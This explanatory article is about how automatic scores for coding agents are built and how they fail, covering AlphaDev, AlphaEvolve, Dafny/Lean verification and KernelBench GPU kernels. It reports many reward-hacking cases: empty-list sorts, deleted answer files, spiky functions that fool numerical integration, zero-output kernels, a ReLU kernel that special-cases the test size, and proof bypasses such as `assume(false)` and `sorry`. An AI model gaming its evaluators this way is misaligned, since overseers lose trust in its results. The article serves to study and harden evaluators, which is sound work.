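# Which engineering tasks give coding agents a reliable automatic score to optimise

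## What an automatic score must do before an agent can optimise it

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code in a loop, using the results to decide its next edit. If each attempt gets a score, the agent can improve a piece of engineering by trial and error. It may make thousands of attempts where a programmer would make a dozen, so a program has to do the scoring. For some engineering tasks, such a program is readily available. For others, the obvious score measures the wrong thing or arrives too late, and sometimes people can't agree on what to measure.

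### A sorting function and its evaluator

An agent might be asked to make a sorting function faster. The *goal* is what the people who set the task want, whether or not they have written it down. Here they presumably want the programs that call the function to finish sooner, with their data still correctly sorted. Nobody can observe that for every attempt, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The natural proxy here is the function's running time on a fixed batch of lists.

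The *evaluator* is the program that accepts or rejects a candidate and gives it a score. Its first part is a *correctness gate*, which runs the candidate on test lists and rejects it if any output is wrong. The gate needs an *oracle*, a source of right answers, to check the outputs. Here the oracle can be an old, trusted sorting function; in other tasks it may be a proof checker or a test suite. The evaluator then times the candidates that pass, and the score is the negative of the running time, so that higher is better.

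A gate can make two kinds of error. A *false reject* is a correct candidate that fails. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts customers by surname but doesn't say which of two Smiths comes first. A gate that requires output identical to the oracle's will reject a correct function that lists the Smiths in the other order. A *false accept* is an incorrect candidate that passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg, an early system for repairing buggy code, a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that passed by always returning an empty list, which has no elements out of order. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the evaluator without doing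 the intended task. The fix is to check that the output holds the same elements as the input, which is easy once someone has seen the trick but hard to think of beforehand.

False accepts also happen without an exploit. TimSort is the default sorting algorithm in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that it runs on billions of devices. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) reports that an attempt to prove the Java version correct found inputs that crash it. According to dj3500, a user of the programming-contest site Codeforces, the smallest such input has 67,108,864 elements. A gate that tests only lists of ordinary length would have passed TimSort every time.

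Google DeepMind built an evaluator for this task. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that assembles sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. AlphaDev is not a language model, but a coding agent would need much the same evaluator. For routines that sort exactly three elements, the gate ran each routine on every unsorted sequence of that length and compared each output with the sorted sequence. For a different function, which unpacks integers in a Google data format, the gate used 80 inputs covering common uses, so a pass is weaker evidence that the code is correct.

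Timing introduced *noise*, the variation in a score when the same candidate is measured again. Other processes on the machine can interrupt the run, or data can be missing from the processor's cache. Mankowitz and colleagues assumed that most such disturbances only make a program look slower, so they took 1,000 measurements, each over 10,000 random inputs, and used the fifth percentile instead of the average. On the routine for lists of up to three elements, AlphaDev beat the human benchmark by about 4 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals extended less than 0.3 per cent to either side. That precision makes the gain believable, which it might not have been from a single measurement.

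The team also had a proxy that was quicker to compute, the number of instructions in the program. For routines without branches (no if–else), shorter programs were reliably faster. The instruction count doesn't give an exact running time, but it puts these candidates in nearly the right order, and a search needs little more than that. A proxy has *rank preservation* if it puts candidates in the same order as the goal would, even if its absolute values are wrong. Once the routines contained branches, shorter programs were no longer reliably faster, and the team had to go back to measuring running time.

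How much such a flaw matters depends on the *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly the number of attempts or the amount of training selects for a high score. AlphaDev examined up to 12 million programs on a task, and a rival random search examined up to 31 trillion. As the number of candidates grows, the top score is more likely to result from a fault in the evaluator. The usual safeguard is a *held-out test*, a check that the agent neither sees nor receives scores from while it works. AlphaDev's routines in effect faced one when the team translated them into C++ for a standard library and timed them on several processor types. Sorting became up to 70 per cent faster for five elements and about 1.7 per cent faster for more than 250,000. Which figure better reflects the goal depends on whether the function's callers sort short or long lists.

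### Searching for one answer, and training a model

Engineers use automatic scores in two ways. The first is to search for a solution to a single problem. The agent produces many candidates, and people keep the best. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, describes this as a case where the training set and the test set are the same, since overfitting to a problem is harmless when it is the only one anyone wants solved. The second is reinforcement learning, which uses the score to update the model's weights. People will use the resulting model on tasks that weren't in its training, so the score has to be right across many tasks.

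The same scoring error has different consequences in search and in training. During a search, a false reject loses one candidate. A false accept is more serious, because the search selects high-scoring candidates and builds on them. In another of the GenProg anecdotes, a program deleted the files that held the target answers, and the evaluator then gave perfect marks to it and all its competitors. Still, a search ends with one program, which somebody can read before using it. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), notes that in training, false accepts reinforce incorrect behaviour and false rejects penalise correct behaviour. Training leaves no single program to inspect, and the bad behaviour may appear elsewhere. AlphaDev falls between the two uses, since it trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, but on one sorting problem at a time and in order to find the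 best program.

### The AlphaEvolve loop

The best-known system for the first use is AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent also from Google DeepMind (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a working initial program, however crude, and marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change with comments. The user also supplies an evaluation function that gives any candidate program one or more numerical scores. For the sorting task, that function would be the gate and timer above. The loop then runs as follows.

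1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, together with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing changes. The user can add equations, papers or other background.
3. A language model writes an edit, as blocks of existing code paired with their replacements. The 2025 version mixed two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a high volume of ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
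4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit to the parent, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns its scores.
6. The child enters the database with its scores, where it can become a parent in turn.

Many copies of these steps run at once. The database keeps the top scorers but also preserves programs that differ from one another, because a population of near-identical programs soon stops yielding new ideas. Apart from that allowance for variety, the evaluator determines which programs are kept. The loop can still advance if nine in ten of the language model's proposals are nonsense, provided that step 5 detects them.

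Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a cloud product, but customers still have to write the evaluator. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* lists gains in warehouse routing, forecasting and processor code, all vendor or customer figures without independent benchmarks. It notes that every case had a number to optimise. Defining that number can take most of the effort. In the study *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and workable rewards that led it to valid solutions.

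### Two accounts of what makes a score good

According to Wei's *verifier's law*, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties, which the sorting task does not fully satisfy.

*Objective truth* requires that everyone agree on what a good solution is. Everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, but "faster" has no agreed meaning until someone fixes the list lengths and the hardware, as the 70 per cent and 1.7 per cent figures show.

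*Fast to verify* means a few seconds per solution, but whether a check is fast enough depends on how many candidates need it. Timing a small sort is well within that limit. However, the random search that Mankowitz and colleagues compared with AlphaDev tried trillions of programs, too many to time, so it counted instructions instead.

*Scalable to verify* means that many checks can run at the same time. They can run in parallel on separate machines, but crowding them onto one machine makes their timings interfere with each other.

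Wei uses *low noise* to mean that verification tracks solution quality as tightly as possible. Random variation between runs weakens that link, but averaging over more runs reduces it. More runs do not reduce a systematic error, such as the one that arises when the test lists are unlike the lists that users sort.

*Continuous reward* means that solutions to one problem can be ranked by how good they are. Running time is continuous. Correctness is pass-or-fail unless one counts how many elements a wrong program puts in the right place, as the random search did. Search depends on continuous reward more than training does. Wei points out that pass-or-fail results average into a smooth score over many problems, but a search works on only one problem, and if every candidate fails, they all score the same and the search has no basis for choosing which to improve.

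Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists three requirements: attempts must be resettable, efficient and open to automatic reward. Resettability is missing from Wei's five, but it belongs there because each candidate should start in a clean environment, as the program that deleted the target files shows.

The Qwen Team judge a verifier on three dimensions. *Scalability* is whether it can produce signals cheaply at the volume training needs. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent the signal reflects. *Robustness* is whether its judgments stay reliable on unusual inputs and as the generator gets stronger. They argue that most existing verifiers meet only two of the three criteria. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but reflect only a small part of the user's intent. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful but exploitable. Human experts are faithful and robust but scarce.

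Scalability corresponds to Wei's second and third properties, and faithfulness roughly to his first and fourth. None of his properties corresponds to robustness, and here the two accounts conflict. Wei treats verifiability as a property of the task, which can be improved in advance by writing an answer key or a good set of tests and doesn't change after that. The Qwen Team argues that it also depends on the model being checked, since a stronger model can exploit a proxy that guides a weak one. They conclude that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, and that for today's coding agents checking a solution has become harder than producing one. In Wei's examples, checking is easier. He says a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works.

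The Qwen Team have the stronger argument on that example. A layperson can see that photographs load, but ten minutes of clicking will not show whether the site leaks private messages or loses data when a server fails. Their general claim goes too far, though, if it is meant to cover every coding task. They cite Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for all programs, but we can still check a 17-instruction routine on every ordering of three elements. A stronger model gains no advantage when the check has no gaps. A flawed check can be exploited even without a strong model, as when GenProg found the empty list by random mutation.

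### Building the evaluator

Google's developer guide for AlphaEvolve gives practical engineering advice on much of this. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* gives four ways to compute a score.

| Method | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | A formula applied to the candidate's output gives the score | The size of the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons |
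| Performance or load test | The speed or memory use of the code is itself the target | Timing a sorting function on the intended processor |
| Deterministic surrogate or simulation | The real measurement is expensive or noisy, and a reliable substitute exists | Counting instructions in a sort without branches |
| Out-of-sample validation | The candidate produces a predictive model or data pipeline | Scoring a forecast on data that the candidate did not train on |

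Many deployments combine two of these, a fast one to guide the search and a slower one to confirm the best results. For example, the random search in the AlphaDev study optimised program length, and at the end the team timed all the correct programs it had found.

The same page says correctness should be a hard gate rather than part of the reward, so a wrong candidate gets a failure score however fast it is. Google Cloud describes this as the primary defence against gaming. Another page of the guide, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, advises partial credit, which seems to conflict with a hard gate. Under partial credit, a program that passes four tests out of five scores 0.8. The page's reason is that AlphaEvolve ignores a program that returns no score, so a near miss would give the search no information. One scoring rule can satisfy both pages. Suppose a wrong sorting function scores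 −100,000 plus the fraction of tests it passes, and a correct one scores the negative of its running time in milliseconds. As long as every correct function takes well under 100 seconds, all correct candidates outrank all wrong ones, and the wrong ones are still ranked by how many tests they pass. If the penalty is too small, a wrong function can outrank a correct one.

Time is the next constraint. Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes so that the loop keeps moving, whereas Novikov and colleagues call it feasible to spend on the order of 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. The first figure is elapsed time and the second is total computation, so 600 machines running in parallel could fit the larger budget into ten minutes. Those with fewer machines can use an *evaluation cascade*, in which every candidate gets a quick check and only the promising ones go on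 to longer tests. A sorting candidate might have to compile, then sort a hundred short lists, then pass the full gate before it runs on the timing machines. A cascade saves money but adds false rejects, since a candidate that would have done well in the last stage may do poorly in the first.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* adds a list of precautions. The evaluator should refuse code that calls certain system functions and confirm that the candidate has not changed the unmarked code. It should run each candidate twice on the same input to catch random answers, and keep the scoring logic in a file hidden from the model. The page also treats a run that ends within microseconds as a probable hard-coded answer, though this rule would also flag any legitimate sort of three elements. It recommends fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable but give the candidate the same test inputs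 each time, so it also recommends that users validate the winners on held-out data.

### Ways in which feedback fails

The tasks people often group together as hard to verify are hard for different reasons, and a remedy for one problem does not solve another.

Feedback may be available but take a lot of computation to obtain. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, classes writing a function from a description as a task that takes little computation to check, and fixing a reported bug in a large code base as one that takes a lot, because each attempt means running the project's tests. Cascades and surrogates reduce the computation needed, and so can prediction. AlphaDev trained a network to estimate running time, and measured the actual running time of fewer than 0.002 per cent of the programs it generated.

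Spending more can also help with *noisy* feedback, because repeated measurements average out some of the variation. This stops working when the improvement an agent has found is too small to distinguish from the noise that remains after as many measurements as the budget allows.

Using more machines does not shorten the wait for *delayed* feedback. Wei gives the example of a diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence, though finding out whether it benefits a population takes years. An agent can therefore only work towards some earlier measurement, and someone has to show that this measurement predicts the later outcome.

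The problem with *contested* feedback is the goal itself. *Benchmarking Real Work* separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is known but hard to check. Code should be correct, secure, efficient and readable, and Masud and colleagues observe that such competing aims are hard to reduce to one number. To produce one anyway, Google Cloud suggests showing an expert pairs of outputs, recording which output the expert prefers in each pair, fitting a logistic regression to the choices and using the fitted formula as the score. This makes the expert's judgment easy to repeat, but colleagues who disagree with that judgment will also disagree with the score.

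Feedback is *missing* when no program can produce a score. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope for this reason. Google Cloud tells customers with such a problem that it is "not yet ready" and that they should first build a surrogate or simulation to produce the score.

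## Algorithms and circuits whose correctness can be checked exactly

For a few engineering tasks, a program can prove that a candidate is correct for every possible input without running it. The check never passes a candidate that violates the specification, however many attempts the agent makes. The remaining weaknesses are in what people specify and how they score the candidates that pass.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

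The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years nobody found a method of this kind that needed fewer and worked on ordinary numbers. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

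Strassen's seven products show why a program can check such a claim exactly. Here a denotes an entry of the first input matrix, b an entry of the second, and c an entry of their product, so a₁₂ is the entry in the first row and second column of the first matrix.

| Product | Outputs it enters |
|---|---|
| p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | +c₁₂, +c₂₂ |
| p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | −c₁₁, +c₁₂ |
| p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | +c₂₁, −c₂₂ |
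| p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | +c₁₁ |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | +c₁₁, +c₂₂ |
| p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | +c₁₁, +c₂₁ |
| p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | +c₂₂ |

By the definition of matrix multiplication, c₁₁ must equal a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The table gives it as p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂, whose terms expand as follows.

- p₄ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂
- p₅ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- p₆ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
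- −p₂ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The other three outputs work out the same way. Since the algebra uses only symbols, the result holds for any numbers in the matrices.

A computer keeps track of this with a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional table with one cell for each combination of an a, a b and a c. The target tensor has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. A cell holds 1 if the product of its a and b is part of its c, and 0 otherwise. Each of Strassen's products is represented by three lists of four numbers, which give the weights on the a's, the weights on the b's and the product's weight in each c. For p₁ the lists are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying one number from each list, in every combination, fills a 64-cell table called a *rank-one term*. The method is correct exactly when the seven terms add up, cell by cell,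 to the target.

For 4 by 4 matrices, the target has 4,096 cells and a candidate has 48 terms, each made of three lists of 16 numbers. The check takes about 400,000 small multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Novikov and colleagues round every number in a candidate to the nearest integer or half-integer before they evaluate it. A computer stores such numbers exactly, so numerical error cannot make a wrong candidate pass. The check therefore rejects any valid method that needs other fractions, such as thirds.

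AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these lists by gradient descent. The score combined the smallest number of terms the program reached with the share of random starts that reached it, so a candidate could score higher without breaking a record. One edit made the program add random noise to the target tensor during the search. Changing the target could be an exploit if the evaluator relied on the error the program reported, but here it was harmless because the finished list still had to reproduce the true tensor.

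The correctness check is exact, but the number of multiplications is only a proxy for speed. One complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so on real matrices AlphaEvolve's method would probably be slower than Strassen's, which uses 49 multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) solved this problem in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used a change of coordinates, which turns one valid list of terms into another of the same length, to find a version with only rational coefficients. It works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0, for which a method with 47 multiplications already existed. They also mention that another group had already announced a similar result. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) keeps the 48 multiplications and improves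 the numerical accuracy, which the original score did not measure either.

The score does not count additions, though they also take time. One version by Dumas and colleagues, applied recursively to n by n matrices, takes about 10.8 × n^2.79 operations in total, compared with about 2n³ for the schoolbook method. By those formulas, it needs fewer operations only when n exceeds roughly 3,400. A variant lowers the coefficient from 10.8 to 7.

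The choice of target also excludes some methods. According to Novikov and colleagues, methods for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they do not correspond to sums of rank-one terms and cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices. Someone who only multiplies 4 by 4 matrices of numbers might consider excluding these methods a false reject.

### A smaller circuit with the same outputs

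When the task is to improve an existing circuit without changing what it computes, the new design can be checked against the old one. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the task of reducing the chip area and power use of an arithmetic circuit from the matrix multiplication unit of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for AI workloads. The circuit was written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and engineers had already optimised it heavily. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. In the sum of two 8-bit numbers, for example, a tenth bit would be unnecessary because it would always be zero.

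Novikov and colleagues required the final proposal to pass "robust verification methods", which they do not name, and TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct. The usual tool is a formal equivalence checker. It connects the original and modified circuits to the same inputs and adds a signal that is 1 whenever any of their outputs differ. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, then searches for an input that makes that signal 1. Any input it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the circuits agree on every input. For a circuit with two 32-bit inputs, testing every possible input would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second.

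The solver sometimes runs out of time, particularly on large multipliers. The candidate's correctness is then unknown, and the safe choice is to reject it. The method also relies on the old design being correct, because an equivalence checker would reject a new circuit that fixed a bug in the old one.

Google integrated the provably safe rewrite into an upcoming TPU. However, the synthesis tools that later turn Verilog into logic gates independently found the same improvement, so the change to the source code may have saved little in the finished chip.

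### Proofs about programs

A proof checker plays a similar role for software. It needs a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program may assume about its input (the preconditions) and what must be true of its output (the postconditions). Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, turn the code and its specification into logical conditions and pass them to an automatic solver. Lean, which mathematicians also use, checks an explicit proof. If the check succeeds, the output satisfies the postconditions for every input that satisfies the preconditions, provided the checker itself has no bugs. This holds no matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. An attempt at such a proof uncovered the crash in Java's TimSort.

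The specification is still a proxy for what people want. Here is a sorting function in Dafny whose specification requires only that the output be in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that begins with "ensures" is the postcondition. It requires that no element in the output be larger than any element after it. The body returns an empty list, as GenProg's program did, and the proof succeeds. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would not be enough, since a list of zeros would pass. The missing line is `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Only a function that sorts its input can satisfy both lines.

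*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models write verified code and how often the specifications are inadequate. Each task supplied a specification, and the model had to write the program and the proof. Models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The team tested nine general-purpose models without special training.

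| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

These are results for models from 2025, and the field moves quickly. On DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs in which the model only has to restore missing proof hints, the best single result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) treats this rise as progress in the models, because the tasks stayed the same. Progress in Lean and Verus is harder to follow. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that no benchmark for either has become standard.

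Bursuc and colleagues then read a random sample of the successes, five for each language and data source. Roughly 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. So in about a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the task was meant to require. The sample is small, and the rate applies only to successes, where weak specifications are probably over-represented because they are easier to satisfy. The team kept another 4,006 Lean tasks separate because their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 succeeded on 38 per cent of these, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks, which also suggests that weak specifications are easier to satisfy.

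Other exploits interfere with the checking itself. In Dafny or Verus, a model can insert `assume(false)`, which makes the checker accept a falsehood, from which any statement can be proved. In Lean, it can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. A model could also replace the postcondition with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. The team blocked these exploits by scanning the model's code for known bypasses and preventing it from editing the specification. Their manual inspection found no cheating that the scan had missed. These measures don't help when the specification was incomplete from the start, so some Lean tasks include unit tests, hidden from the model, that check whether the specification captured the intent.

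If the agent also writes the specification, it sets the standard its program is checked against. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) gave six models problems in plain English and asked for verified Dafny programs. Without further help, five models produced no verified programs, while the sixth, Gemma 4-31B, solved up to 55 per cent of the problems within five attempts. Some failures reflect unfamiliarity with Dafny's syntax, but the study also concludes that models struggle to infer complex specifications from scratch. Verification showed only that each successful program met the specification its model wrote.

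### Exact problems with approximate checks

Agents can exploit a mathematically exact problem when the evaluator only approximates its definition. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The first one they tried was to find a function f that overlaps strongly with a shifted copy of itself, for every shift t between 0 and 1. The overlap is the integral of f(x)f(x + t), and the score is the smallest overlap divided by the square of the integral of |f|. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411.

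The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Every time, it eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. Numerical integration evaluates a function at a finite number of points and estimates the rest from them. A function that is zero except for narrow spikes at exactly those points gets the same estimate as one that is high everywhere, although its true integral is close to zero. Here the proven upper bound made the false scores easy to recognise. On a problem with no known bound, researchers could have mistaken them for a discovery.

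To fix this, Georgiev and colleagues propose allowing only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width and whose integrals are finite sums. The overlap changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the step width, so the smallest overlap occurs at one of a finite number of shifts, and the evaluator can compute it without sampling. The team did not return to this problem, but they improved the earlier records on the related problems where they used the same restriction. In one case, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from about 0.902 to 0.961 using a function with 50,000 steps.

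They saw similar cheating when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at sample points. For example, a function that must never be negative can dip below zero between grid points. A finer grid leaves less room for such dips but doesn't rule them out.

A tolerance is safe if a theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists whenever the error is within it. One team tried to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, all touching it and none overlapping. The evaluator added up the overlaps, and the team accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ because they could prove that an exact arrangement then exists. This gave a new record of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. For another problem, about spreading points evenly over a sphere, they accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ without such a proof, and they describe those results as high-precision candidates and leave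 certification to future work. Code for graphics processors also needs a tolerance, because floating-point arithmetic rounds its results.

A proof can also show that a construction works beyond the cases the evaluator scored. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite spaces whose size depends on a prime number. The evaluator averaged the size of each construction over many primes, but checking examples cannot prove a formula for infinitely many primes. Google's Deep Think wrote a proof for a three-dimensional construction, and AlphaProof, another Google system, translated it into Lean for checking. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

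### The shortage of complete specifications

Two lines can specify the result of sorting, and a table of zeros and ones can specify matrix multiplication, but most software has no such short definition. Most of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks ask for a single function, and solutions are typically under 100 lines. The researchers name formal specifications for realistic repository work as a future challenge. Even a full specification of what a program computes usually omits how fast it runs on the user's hardware, how much memory it uses and whether another engineer can maintain it.

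An existing program can partly serve as the specification when the task is to make it faster or smaller without changing its behaviour, as with the TPU circuit. A bug fix or a new feature requires behaviour that the program lacks, so somebody has to describe it, usually in a paragraph of English and a handful of tests.

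## GPU kernels with measured speed and sampled correctness

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), where thousands of threads each compute part of the result. Neural networks run as long sequences of kernels, so faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and use. Speeding up kernels suits a coding agent because a reference program already exists. Many researchers write their networks in PyTorch, a library with working kernels for the standard operations, and a new kernel has to produce the same results faster. Kernel engineers rarely have an equivalence checker like those for circuits, so they run both versions on sample inputs and compare the outputs, allowing for rounding.

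### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, turned this comparison into a benchmark of 250 tasks: 100 single operations such as a matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 whole networks. Each task gives the model a reference written in PyTorch and a function that generates random inputs of a fixed size. The model writes a replacement, and the evaluator runs both on five random inputs. Every number in the candidate's output must satisfy

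|candidate − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. The original check set both to 0.01. If the candidate passes, the evaluator times both programs over repeated runs and divides the reference's time by the candidate's to get a speedup. A benchmark-wide measure called fast_p then gives the share of tasks on which a model wrote a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch's.

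In early 2025 the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks, but repeated attempts quickly raised the score. On the short sequences, DeepSeek-V3 went from 4 per cent with one attempt to 37 per cent with a hundred, and letting models revise their kernels after seeing errors and timings raised the best result from 36 to 72 per cent. An agent can therefore use the score to improve its kernels. The score became a standard measure of progress and a reward for training models, so its errors began to matter more.

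### Wrong kernels that pass

One of the single operations is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one. The KernelBench version has 393,216 numbers in each list, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The absolute tolerance of 10⁻² is about 4,000 times larger. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that a kernel that returns all zeros is therefore within the tolerance on every element and passes every trial.

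*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports two kernels that passed this way. One applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of the whole list, so its outputs added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored a speedup of 1.74, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output and scored a speedup of 283. The team investigated it because no kernel could move the required data that fast. Both kernels appeared in ordinary sampling, before anyone had applied optimisation pressure.

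KernelBench has since tightened its tolerance to 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers, but an output of all zeros still passes on the softmax task. At 16-bit precision, where the tolerance remains 10⁻², zeros pass on 4 of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues examined. To fix this, they divide the total error by the size of the reference output, which gives zeros an error of 100 per cent, against a limit of 2 per cent. They also check properties that a correct output must have, such as softmax values adding up to one.

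A better tolerance does not help if the test inputs never exercise the code. KernelBench draws most inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so they are never negative. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero, so it does nothing to these inputs. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged at the exact size used in the test and called a genuine ReLU kernel at any other size. It scored a speedup of 374, the highest in their study. Negative numbers at the original size would have exposed the shortcut, but more random trials from the same range or inputs of other sizes would not.

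Sometimes the reference implementation is at fault. Zhang and colleagues found and removed three tasks whose correct output is zero for every input. One of them subtracts the mean from a group of numbers and then takes the mean of the result. A kernel that simply returns zeros is correct and can achieve a speedup of 30 to 200 times, so the task doesn't measure whether a model can write kernels.

For the rest, they added hidden tests that multiply the usual inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negated inputs caught the most failures. The scaled ones exposed different errors, such as a variance formula that loses most of its accuracy on large inputs because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

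### A slow baseline inflates the speedup

A correct kernel can also get a misleading score if the evaluator compares it with something slower than what people use in practice. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a TF32 mode that multiplies matrices of 32-bit numbers up to eight times faster by keeping fewer digits. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench measured PyTorch with it off. A candidate that merely called NVIDIA's matrix library with TF32 on would appear much faster than the baseline. If the correctness check accepts the lower precision from candidates, the evaluator should allow it in the baseline too.

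When Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 for the baseline and applied their hidden tests, GPT-5.5's mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its correct kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. All seven models they tested ended below 1. The effect of each change varied by task. On short sequences, where matrix multiplication takes most of the time, the new baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's mean from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

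The kernels can still be useful with a mean below 1, because an engineer can keep PyTorch's version wherever it is faster. GPT-5.5 beat the corrected baseline on 53 per cent of the tasks. The models had only five independent attempts at each task and no feedback, which is much less than an agent gets. But the comparison was with PyTorch's default mode. PyTorch's compiler, which combines operations automatically, would have been harder to beat.

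Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from NVIDIA, measure kernels against the limits of the hardware. Their lower bound on running time is the larger of two figures: the arithmetic required divided by the GPU's peak rate, and the data that must move divided by its memory bandwidth. With T for the candidate's time, B for a baseline's time and L for the bound, the score is

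(B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L)).

If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a candidate that takes 75 scores 50/75, or 0.67. Matching the baseline scores 0.5, and reaching the bound scores 1. Across the workloads tested, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with distance from the bound (r = 0.10). A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the hardware allows.

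For a search on a single task, the baseline matters less than these results suggest. Both the speedup and NVIDIA's score rise as running time falls, so they rank correct candidates in the same order, and a poor baseline doesn't change the winner. A poor baseline does affect averages over many tasks, the size of training rewards, and the decision to replace the existing kernel.

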